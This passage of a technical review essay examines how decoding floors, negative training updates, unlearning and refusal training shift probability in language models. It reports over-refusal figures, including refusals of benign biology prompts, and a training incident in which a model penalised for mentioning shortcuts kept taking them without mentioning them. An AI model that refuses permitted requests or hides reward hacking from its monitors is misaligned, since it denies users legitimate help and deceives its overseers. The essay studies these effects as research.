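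The other reason is the floor. In one example, the model gave "no", the right answer, a probability of 91.2 per cent and "yes" 8.8 per cent. Random sampling would choose "yes" about one time in eleven, but "yes" falls just below the floor, so a decoder with a floor always answers "no". Yin and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions with random sampling. On average, VCD improved accuracy by 2.0 points and the floor alone improved it by 1.4. The floor accounts for most of the gain, but less than the "nearly all" they claim.

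In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism to captions and newer models. The table shows the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one absent object, so lower is better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
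| Floor and VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Floor and SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Floor alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Always the likeliest token | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On the two newer models, adding either contrast to the floor made captions worse by 3.5 to 6.1 points. The floor was the same in each case, so the extra errors came from choosing differently among tokens that had all cleared it. They look like the result of picking a runner-up token, such as mentioning a fork beside a plate when a fork is plausible but absent.

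Some of the harm may also come from the text the model has already written. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCOR* that contrastive methods made captions more descriptive. In a separate test, they had a model continue either a neutral opening or one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. The descriptive opening raised the share of continuations that mentioned an object not in the image from 20.0 to 31.7 per cent, although the share of mentioned objects that were absent hardly changed.

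### Some contrasts do favour the right object

Chen and colleagues agree that the floor and a bias towards "yes" can distort results, but find a real effect in some methods. They showed models 2,000 images, each with five objects to choose from, and compared the scores of true and false objects before applying any floor. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right answer. AvisC is another method that alters the model's internal representation of the image.

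| Method | Questions where the contrast favoured the true object | Accuracy | Accuracy at triple strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

Increasing the strength helped the two methods that nearly always favoured the true object and hurt the other two. SID corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 right ones wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong. The ranking can change with the model, however. On the larger version of another model, InstructBLIP, ICD lowered accuracy from 21.8 to 12.8 per cent.

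Bendre and colleagues' data partly support this. In all three of their models, SID raised the scores of real objects more on average than those of absent ones, while VCD did the reverse. They object that SID raises the scores of absent objects too, but only the difference matters, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Even so, SID produced worse captions than the floor alone on the newer models, so picking the right object from a list of five may not carry over to writing a description. Chen and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023.

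Results for models that process sound also vary. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that contrasting normal with altered audio raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one set of tests from 69.6 to 82.7 per cent. The baseline always took the likeliest token, so the floor can't explain the gain. On another set, the same method lowered Audio Flamingo 3's score from 75.0 to 73.9.

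Later versions of contrastive decoding generally keep the probability floor. *PromptCD* (2026), which contrasts a helpful prompt with an unhelpful one, uses the floor to prevent gibberish. *LoopCD* (2026) applies contrastive decoding to reasoning and tests whether contrasting with random noise works as well. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies the contrast only when the model is uncertain.

These experiments show that overruling the most likely token does not in itself make text incoherent, and can improve it if the replacement is plausible. Without a plausibility rule, scoring tokens by a difference in log probabilities can favor noise in the low-probability tail and ruin the text. The rule only keeps the text readable, and whether the replacement is true depends on what the contrast favors.

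The same safeguard doesn't always work for other vetoes. When the top token has a probability of 0.99, contrastive decoding with a floor of 0.1 keeps it. If a hard ban removes that token, the model has to choose from the tokens that share the remaining 0.01, however poor they are.

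## Where does the probability go when training penalises a likely output?

A blocked token gets its old probability back when a developer switches off the mask, but training changes the model's weights, so its effects stay. A negative update is a training step that lowers the probability of a given output. Like a mask, it frees probability for other outputs, but it divides that probability among them differently.

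### One negative update

Suppose training penalises a token y by reducing log p(y). This quantity equals y's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Its slope is therefore 1 − p(y) for y's own logit and −p(j) for the logit of any other token j. One step of gradient descent, with step size η,

- lowers y's logit by η(1 − p(y)), and
- raises every other token's logit by η p(j), which is η times that token's own probability.

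The table applies one step, with η set to 1, to three tokens, and compares it with a mask.

| Token | Before | Mask on A | Penalty on A | Penalty on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The penalty on A lowers its logit by 0.4 and raises the logits of B and C by 0.3 and 0.1. B, the runner-up, gains the most probability and goes from 3 times as likely as C to 3.7 times. A mask would have kept that ratio at 3.

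The penalty on C lowers its logit by 0.9 and raises those of A and B by 0.6 and 0.3. B's probability falls even though its logit rises, because A's logit rises more and the probabilities must sum to one. A gains all the probability that B and C lose.

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), Ren and Sutherland call this shift of probability towards the most likely output the squeezing effect. They prove that in a simple softmax classifier, the most likely of the unpenalised outputs always gains probability. The other unpenalised outputs tend to lose it when the distribution is peaked or the penalised output was already unlikely.

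Squeezing takes probability from unlikely tokens and makes the text more predictable, which is the opposite of a push into the tail. It can still do harm by making the model overconfident. In the example, A rises from 0.60 to 0.71 without any new evidence that A is right.

When the training step is small, an unpenalised token gains probability only if its probability plus the penalised token's exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.46 here. If C is penalised, B does not gain, because 0.30 + 0.10 is only 0.40. The most likely token's probability is always at least as large as the sum of squares, so a small penalty on that token raises the probability of every other token, including those in the tail.

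The tail gains more when there is no runner-up. If thousands of tokens shared the 0.40 that A doesn't have, they would receive all the probability A lost. *R³L* (2026) describes a similar danger in reinforcement learning, where the freed probability spreads across the vocabulary if most of a model's attempts are confidently wrong and training has hardly any correct ones to reinforce.

Repeating the penalty changes which tokens lose probability. After two steps against A, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.23, 0.64 and 0.13. A is now unlikely, so the third step takes probability from C as well. After five steps, the probabilities are 0.002, 0.975 and 0.023. Masking A during decoding would have left B with only 0.75, so a trained veto can make the runner-up much more dominant than a decoding rule would.

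A real model uses the same weights to produce the logits for every token and every prompt, so an update also changes the probabilities of similar outputs elsewhere. The arithmetic above leaves this out because it treats each logit as if training could adjust it separately. In Ren and Sutherland's example, training a network to recognise a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to read a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

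### Squeezing during preference training

DPO combines a negative update on the rejected answer with a positive one on the preferred answer. If the two answers differ at their first token, both updates apply to the same prefix there. In the simple arithmetic, their effects on the logits of all other tokens cancel, leaving the preferred token's logit higher and the rejected token's lower. After that token the prefixes differ, so no positive update directly opposes the negative one.

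The rejected answer is also often unlikely before training begins. In off-policy training, the answers come from people or other models, so the model being trained might never have generated them. On-policy training uses the model's own answers, which tend to be more probable.

Ren and Sutherland tested off-policy DPO on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs of answers from each of two datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of both answers, rephrasings of them, answers to other questions and random strings of words. The gap between preferred and rejected answers widened as intended, but the probabilities of all these responses eventually fell, including those of the preferred answers.

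To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's likeliest next token at each position in the preferred answers. The average total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary training on the preferred answers had raised their log-probability by less, from −130 to −90. The rise in the top tokens is strong evidence of squeezing, because almost everything else they measured was losing probability.

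The top tokens don't necessarily form a sentence, since each one follows a prefix from the dataset rather than the previous top token. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO, but the measurement doesn't test this directly.

Their remedy was to train the model, before DPO, to produce the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones, so that the later penalty would not act on very unlikely text. This model initially did slightly worse than one trained the ordinary way, winning 47 per cent of their head-to-head comparisons whether the judge was ChatGPT or Claude. After four passes of DPO, it won 69 per cent with ChatGPT as the judge and 60 per cent with Claude.

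### When the preferred answer loses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. This can be harmless if the probability moves to another good answer, such as the same word with a space in front. In their experiments, the probability sometimes moved to an answer with the opposite meaning.

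In one experiment, models were trained on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39.

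The simple arithmetic can't explain this result, because in it the preferred token always gains probability. In Razin and colleagues' explanation, the model summarises the prefix as a list of numbers and multiplies it by each token's own list to get that token's logit. Tokens with related meanings often have similar lists. Training the model to prefer one token to another moves the summary in the direction of the difference between their lists, which may raise a third token's logit more than the preferred token's.

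A toy model with two numbers per list shows how. Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (2, 1) and "Yes" (−2, −1), and let the summary start at (1, 0). "No" and "Never" then both have a logit of 2, and "Yes" has −2. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1). If each step adds this to the summary and the tokens' lists stay fixed, the logit of "No" stays at 2, while "Never" loses 1 and "Yes" gains 1 at every step.

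| Steps | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Probability first moves from "Never" to "No", then from "No" to "Yes". The lead of "No" over "Never" grows throughout, so a developer who watched only that lead would think the training was working.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs that differed in this score. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, and in the sets with the lowest scores they gained probability. The number of characters the two answers shared did not predict the losses.

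In practice, training intended to make two models refuse more unsafe requests made them refuse fewer. For each request, two answers were sampled from the model, and a refusal was labelled as better than a non-refusal. The models already refused so often that both answers were refusals for over 70 per cent of the requests, so the training mostly penalised one refusal in favour of another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

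In this case, penalising one likely output moved probability to a bad runner-up, compliance with a harmful request, which is fluent text rather than a string of odd tokens. When training used only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar answers, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answers also raised the rate, but by less.

### How hard to press on an unlikely output

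Some penalties weaken as an output becomes unlikely. An early example is unlikelihood training, which Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves. Alongside ordinary training, it penalises unwanted tokens, such as words already in the context, by minimising −log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. A later stage applies the same penalty to repeated phrases in the model's own text. Human raters preferred the resulting text to text from top-p sampling and from beam search with a ban on repeated sequences.

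The table shows how far three penalties lower a token's logit in one step with a step size of 1.

| Token's probability | Reduce log p | Unlikelihood | Reduce p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Reducing log p has its greatest effect on tokens the model almost never produces. Because log p has no lower limit, training can keep reducing it long after the model has effectively stopped producing the output. The other two penalties have almost no effect by then.

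The consequences are easiest to see in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, such as private information, without retraining the whole model. A common method, gradient ascent, reduces the log-probability of the text the model should forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat, which they had trained on biographies of 200 fictitious authors. When they tried to make the model forget some of these authors, its general performance quickly fell to zero and it wrote gibberish.

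The output was often repetitive, as squeezing would predict. But squeezing at a single prefix doesn't explain why answers to unrelated questions also collapsed. Gradient ascent caused that damage by continuing to change the shared weights after the model had forgotten the text.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is DPO without the preferred answer. It multiplies the gradient ascent step by

2r^β / (1 + r^β),

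where r is the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning, and β controls how quickly the penalty fades. The multiplier starts at 1. If β is 1, it drops to 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before. As β approaches zero, the fading disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. In the experiment on forgetting 10 per cent of the authors, only NPO combined with continued training on the other authors both forgot the data to a meaningful degree and largely preserved general performance. With adjusted settings, it could forget up to 90 per cent.

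NPO replaced gibberish with wrong answers. When asked about an author it had been trained to forget, the model answered fluently and in the usual form but got the details wrong. This may count as success for unlearning, because a model that had never seen the biographies would also get the details wrong. But if NPO were used to penalise false statements, the model would only replace one false statement with another.

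Preference training can use a similar safeguard. FTPO's margin was one such safeguard in the experiments on banned phrases, where ordinary DPO lowered writing quality. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) multiplies the rejected answer's term by a gate that depends on the answer's average token probability. In the paper's standard setting, the gate keeps 99 per cent of the term when that average is 0.20, half at 0.10 and about 2 per cent at 0.02.

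The table shows changes in log-probability measured on a 410-million-parameter model. IPO and Cal-DPO are variants of DPO that train towards a fixed target instead of widening the gap without limit.

| Method | Gap between preferred and rejected | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Rejected answers taught first, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
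| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ordinary DPO produced the widest gap between preferred and rejected answers of these methods, but it took the most probability from unrelated answers. Ren and Sutherland's remedy protected unrelated answers somewhat but didn't help preferred ones. The gate did best for both kinds of answer, but Cal-DPO came close without a gate, so limiting the gap may matter as much as detecting unlikely answers.

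These figures don't measure the quality of what the model writes. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested performance using a similar gate on a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images. Ordinary DPO left the model's score on the multiple-choice test MMBench at 84.9, while the paper's method raised it to 89.6. But the method also included a gentler first stage of training and more of the model's own wrong answers, so the gain can't be attributed to the gate alone.

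*A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that restricting penalties on unlikely tokens during reinforcement learning made the model's choices more random and led training to collapse. Squeezing reduces randomness, so it may help stabilise a model that is becoming too random, even though it harms one that is already too predictable.

### Learning only from wrong answers

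If penalties generally pushed models into unreliable text, training with penalties alone should ruin them. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of training on maths problems. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems, and a program checked the final answers. One version only penalised wrong solutions, another only reinforced right ones, and two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, did both.

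The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution in 1 attempt or in 256.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
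| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Penalties alone raised the first-attempt score on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as the standard algorithms did, and kept the model's full range of solutions. Reinforcing only right solutions narrowed that range. At 256 attempts, the AIME differences amount to only a few problems, since each of the 30 is worth 3.3 points. The gap on MATH, 96.9 per cent with penalties alone against 91.2 per cent with only right solutions reinforced, is stronger evidence.

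The result fits the softmax arithmetic, because the freed probability went to solutions the model was already fairly likely to produce, and many of those were correct. Before training, the model could solve nearly all the MATH problems within 256 attempts. A model with no correct solution among its likely candidates would probably switch to another wrong one. Zhu and colleagues tested two Qwen models on maths and note that their approach suits models that start with strong abilities.

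Such penalties are safer when the model trains on its own current outputs. If each penalty reduces log p, a token with a probability of 0.001 receives a nearly full-sized step when penalised, but the model samples it only about once in a thousand attempts at that position. The average effect is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), the last column in the table of penalties. An off-policy dataset can contain the same unlikely token in every pass, so the token can receive a nearly full-sized step each time.

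The penalty on a particular mistake also ends once the model stops making it, because new samples no longer contain it. Razin and colleagues drew their pairs from the model before training, so DPO could keep penalising the rejected refusals after they became unlikely. This may help to explain why sampling from the model did not protect the refusals. Their pairs also often ranked one acceptable answer above another, whereas Zhu and colleagues penalised only solutions with wrong final answers.

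A wrong solution can contain many good tokens, but training penalises every token in it, including routine phrases such as "The answer is". Zhu and colleagues note that the factor 1 − p protects phrases the model is almost certain of. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) likewise finds that penalties are most useful where the model was uncertain, because they can remove a wrong branch, and warns that they can add noise where it was confident. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and tries to identify which tokens in wrong solutions training should not penalise.

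Models also seem to learn more from penalties when the wrong answer is plausible. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, found that penalising plausible wrong answers improved accuracy on multiple-choice questions more than penalising other wrong answers. Training on correct answers alone barely reduced the probability of the plausible wrong ones. Their model chose between options by comparing likelihoods, so the experiment shows that negative examples help a model recognise errors, but not how they affect the text it generates.

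Squeezing can still happen when a model trains on its own sampled solutions, because these include occasional unlikely tokens. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the penalties shift probability toward the dominant line of reasoning and away from valid but less likely ones. Huo, Wang and colleagues (*SPS*, 2026) found that more GRPO training did not steadily increase the share of problems a model could solve in 128 attempts, and they attribute this to squeezing.

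Their method alternates GRPO with a stage in which the model learns to reproduce a selection of its own earlier solutions, favouring unlikely ones. On one maths competition, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score at 128 attempts from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent. That supports the idea that training had concentrated probability too much, but it doesn't show that the penalties were responsible. GRPO also reinforces correct solutions, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments that reinforcement caused the narrowing.

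What replaces a penalised output also depends on what the training signal can detect. In the maths experiments, every wrong answer was penalised, so only a correct answer avoided the penalty. In a training accident that Google described in October 2026, a model was penalised for shortcuts it discussed in its written reasoning. It then mentioned shortcuts less often, but more often took them without mentioning them.

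## Does refusal training harm coherence, calibration or factual accuracy?

Refusal training teaches the model to produce a refusal instead, whereas a mask only removes tokens and leaves the decoder to choose from the rest. Once the refusal is the most likely output, as in the earlier embezzlement example, the decoder doesn't have to sample from the low-probability tail.

Models learn this replacement easily. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on ten examples. The share of harmful requests it answered safely rose from 38 per cent to between 88 and 98 per cent, depending on which dataset the examples came from. They conclude that the training mostly activates knowledge the model already has.

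The worry about vetoes is stronger where no ready-made replacement fits. On a borderline request, an answer and a refusal may both be fairly likely, and the model may refuse when it shouldn't. In a partial answer, the model has to write without the details it has learned to withhold. On some political subjects, training may discourage the true answer while the model still gives some answer.

To isolate the effect of refusal training, researchers need to compare versions of the same model trained with and without refusal examples. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot isn't enough, because developers train chatbots to do many things besides refuse.

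### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. XSTest and OR-Bench are two early collections of such requests.

Xie and colleagues tested s1.1-7B on XSTest before and after safety training. The original model refused none of the harmless requests. After training on about 1,000 examples from either the DirectRefusal or the STAR-1 dataset, it refused about half of the harmless requests, often with a stock phrase such as "I should not answer this question".

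The model refused only 19 per cent with a third dataset, R1-ACT, which teaches it to assess whether a request is harmful before responding. When Xie and colleagues used only ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful requests, the refusal rate rose to 56 per cent. The over-refusal therefore depended heavily on whether the examples taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Current commercial models do well on the older collections, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes as close to saturated, with little room left for improvement. On OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult set, Claude Opus 5 still failed to answer 23.6 per cent of prompts. The model itself refused only 6.2 per cent. A separate classifier, which can stop a request before or during generation, blocked the other 17.4 per cent, and those blocks are not evidence of how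 training changed the model.

Automatic scoring can also mislead. Across a wider set of prompts, a search for stock refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 per cent, while judges who considered the whole response put it at 20.9 per cent. The model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, which made the reply slightly incoherent.

Refusal rates also vary widely by subject. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four commercial models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent and Gemini-3-Flash refused none, although GPT-4o's rate reached 2 per cent in Zulu.

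*RefusalBench* (2026) found that refusal rates on prompts about biological research ranged from zero for DeepSeek R1 to 97.2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude refused 91.7 per cent of the time even on prompts that the benchmark classed as benign, though there were only 12 of these, each tried five times. A biologist who asked an ordinary question would get a readable reply that didn't help.

### From bare refusals to partial answers

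In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety training to reduce this loss. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training that judges the safety of the answer instead of deciding from the request alone whether to comply. During reinforcement learning, each response earns

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general overview without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. If even an overview would be unsafe, the model can still earn a reward by explaining its refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

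Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to give refusals and the other to give safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

A grading model rated safe completions as safer on requests that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Among safe responses, helpfulness rose slightly for these requests and for benign ones, and by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious ones. Some of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice at least one point more.

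Human reviewers reached a similar conclusion on 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30 per cent.

Reviewers would probably not have preferred the text so often if withholding details had made it visibly confused. But the reviewers didn't check facts, and Yuan and colleagues didn't measure calibration, so a partial answer could still contain fluent errors. The experiment also compares only two kinds of safety training, so it can't show how a model with either kind differs from a model with none.

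*ALTSTEER* (2026) also aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing whether the model refuses.

### The safety tax on reasoning

Refusal training can also worsen answers to questions the model was never trained to refuse. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained s1.1-32B, a later version of s1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. In one set, DirectRefusal, every answer was a refusal preceded by the same kind of short, fixed reasoning. In the other, from the SafeChain dataset, long reasoning preceded each answer. The table gives the results as percentages.

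| Safety training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Long reasoning | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Average accuracy on the three reasoning tests fell from 63.4 per cent to 32.5 per cent after training on direct refusals, and to 56.3 per cent after training with long reasoning. The model's creators had built it by training an ordinary Qwen model to reason. That Qwen model averaged 40.8 per cent, so training on direct refusals lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it.

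A shift to low-probability outputs doesn't explain this well, because the safety data didn't block correct answers to maths problems. The training changed weights that the model also uses for maths. After five passes through 1,000 examples that contained hardly any reasoning, the model may have learned to reason less about everything.

Some of the lost accuracy may also come from extreme over-refusal, if the model learned to refuse maths problems. Xie and colleagues found that after similar training, a smaller model's answers to MATH500 shared little wording with its earlier ones. They attribute this to the model repeating refusal phrases from its safety training.

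Safety training can reduce accuracy without making a model safer. When Huang and colleagues trained another reasoning model, LIMO32B, on the SafeChain examples, its GPQA score fell from 49.5 to 41.4 per cent, and its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on the same examples lost only one point on GPQA. A larger DeepSeek model had written those examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that training on familiar text does less damage.

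Xie and colleagues tested that idea by having s1.1-7B rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training it on them. Without safety training, the model averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests and 38.3 per cent on three safety tests. The table shows the averages after safety training.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original wording | Safety, rewritten |
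|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal, more than half for R1-ACT and only a fifth for STAR-1. Familiar wording might help because, as with penalties on log p, a training step changes the logits of unlikely tokens more than those of likely ones. Training on unlikely tokens can therefore do harm even if the model never samples one afterwards.

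But rewriting changes more than familiarity. For DirectRefusal, it may also have made the short, fixed reasoning longer and more varied. R1-ACT is a better test because its original examples already included structured reasoning.

Xie and colleagues also found that accuracy fell most in the models whose maths answers had drifted furthest from the original model's. This is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment, because a model that used to answer correctly has to change its answers to get them wrong.

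Xie and colleagues taught a small model, s1.1-7B, to refuse without losing reasoning ability by using low-rank training on rewritten DirectRefusal examples. Low-rank training leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small number of added ones. The model scored 59.2 per cent on reasoning and 98.7 on safety. Under the same settings, the original examples didn't change its safety score, so the rewritten ones were also easier to learn from. In s1.1-32B, where the researchers changed all the weights, rewriting the examples reduced the reasoning loss from 21.4 to 8.3 points.

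Researchers still disagree about whether the safety tax is unavoidable. The SafeChain paper reported that its data could even improve some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues' results contradict this. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls the loss inevitable in its definition of the safety tax and notes that earlier attempts to remove it still left a slight loss.

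*SAVeR²* (2026) instead defines the tax as any drop from the original model's reasoning performance, so a method can avoid it entirely. The paper's method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then uses reinforcement learning on examples of moderate difficulty.

Comparing a model before and after safety training measures the effect of the added examples, but doesn't separate out the effect of refusing. Training on 1,000 equally short and unfamiliar answers to harmless questions might do as much damage. A control model trained on such answers would show how much of the damage comes from the refusals.

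### Calibration in base and chat models

Chat models often concentrate their probability on fewer answers than base models do. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions whose correct probabilities are known. For example, if a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, a model predicting the colour of a random marble should give "red" a probability of about 50 per cent, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7 per cent.

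In another task, models had to complete a sentence about drawing a number at random from a short range. Ideally, the most likely token would have had an average probability of 23 per cent. The actual average was 28 per cent in base models and 66 per cent in chat models. The base models put between 82 and 96 per cent of their probability on valid numbers, so their lower figure isn't mainly due to their putting probability on irrelevant words. The chat models did worse even though their prompts, unlike the base models', included an explicit request for calibrated probabilities.

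Squeezing would produce this pattern, but Lovering and colleagues compared finished models, so they can't tell which part of the training caused it. Also, the most likely number stayed the same after training in only 48 per cent of cases. If training had just sharpened the base model's preferences, the most likely number should have changed less often.

The usual kind of calibration, which compares confidence with accuracy, also tends to get worse during the training that follows pretraining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm it even when they improve accuracy. Chat formatting contributes, because a tuned model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer from a user.

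*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) narrows down the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If 35 of the 50 named Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70 per cent. The base model and a version trained to imitate good answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version with additional DPO training was significantly miscalibrated.

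The paper's explanation is that ordinary training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If answers given with 70 per cent confidence were right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering that confidence would reduce the average penalty, so training should easily correct the mismatch. DPO rewards a wider gap between preferred and rejected answers, which does not similarly push confidence to match accuracy.

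However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that imitation can make calibration worse. Label smoothing, which moves a small share of the target probability from the example's token to other tokens, reduced calibration error in every combination of model and dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found, by contrast, that training models directly on the correct answers to a task reduced expected calibration error, to about 7 per cent on CommonsenseQA. Reinforcement learning with GRPO improved accuracy by about 3 per cent more than this did, but left most confidence values close to 1, as before.

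None of these comparisons separates the effect of refusal examples from that of the rest of the training, and calibration can change without any refusals. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) trained copies of one Qwen model in different ways on the same maths problems, then tested whether each copy's confidence before it began reasoning reflected how hard a problem was. The copy trained on worked solutions scored 0.526 on average, where 0.5 is chance. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.320, so it tended to be more confident on harder problems.

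The effect of refusal training on calibration is therefore still unknown. The safety-tax experiments have a suitable design because they start from the same model, but they measured accuracy, not confidence. Repeating them to measure confidence would require separating the probability of a refusal from the probabilities of the answers. For example, a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.8 before safety training, and afterwards give a refusal 0.5 and "Paris" 0.4. When it answers, it still answers "Paris" 80 per cent of the time, so its confidence in the fact has not changed. Treating 0.4 as its confidence would understate how confident it is.

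### When the true answer is discouraged

Politically restricted subjects are the most direct test of factual accuracy, because models often answer questions about them instead of refusing. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They counted refusals separately from answers that missed the key facts completely.

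When prompted in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the others refused at most 2.8 per cent. The share of completely inaccurate answers ranged from 6 to 10 per cent for the other models and from 8 to 22 per cent for the Chinese models, of which DeepSeek had the highest.

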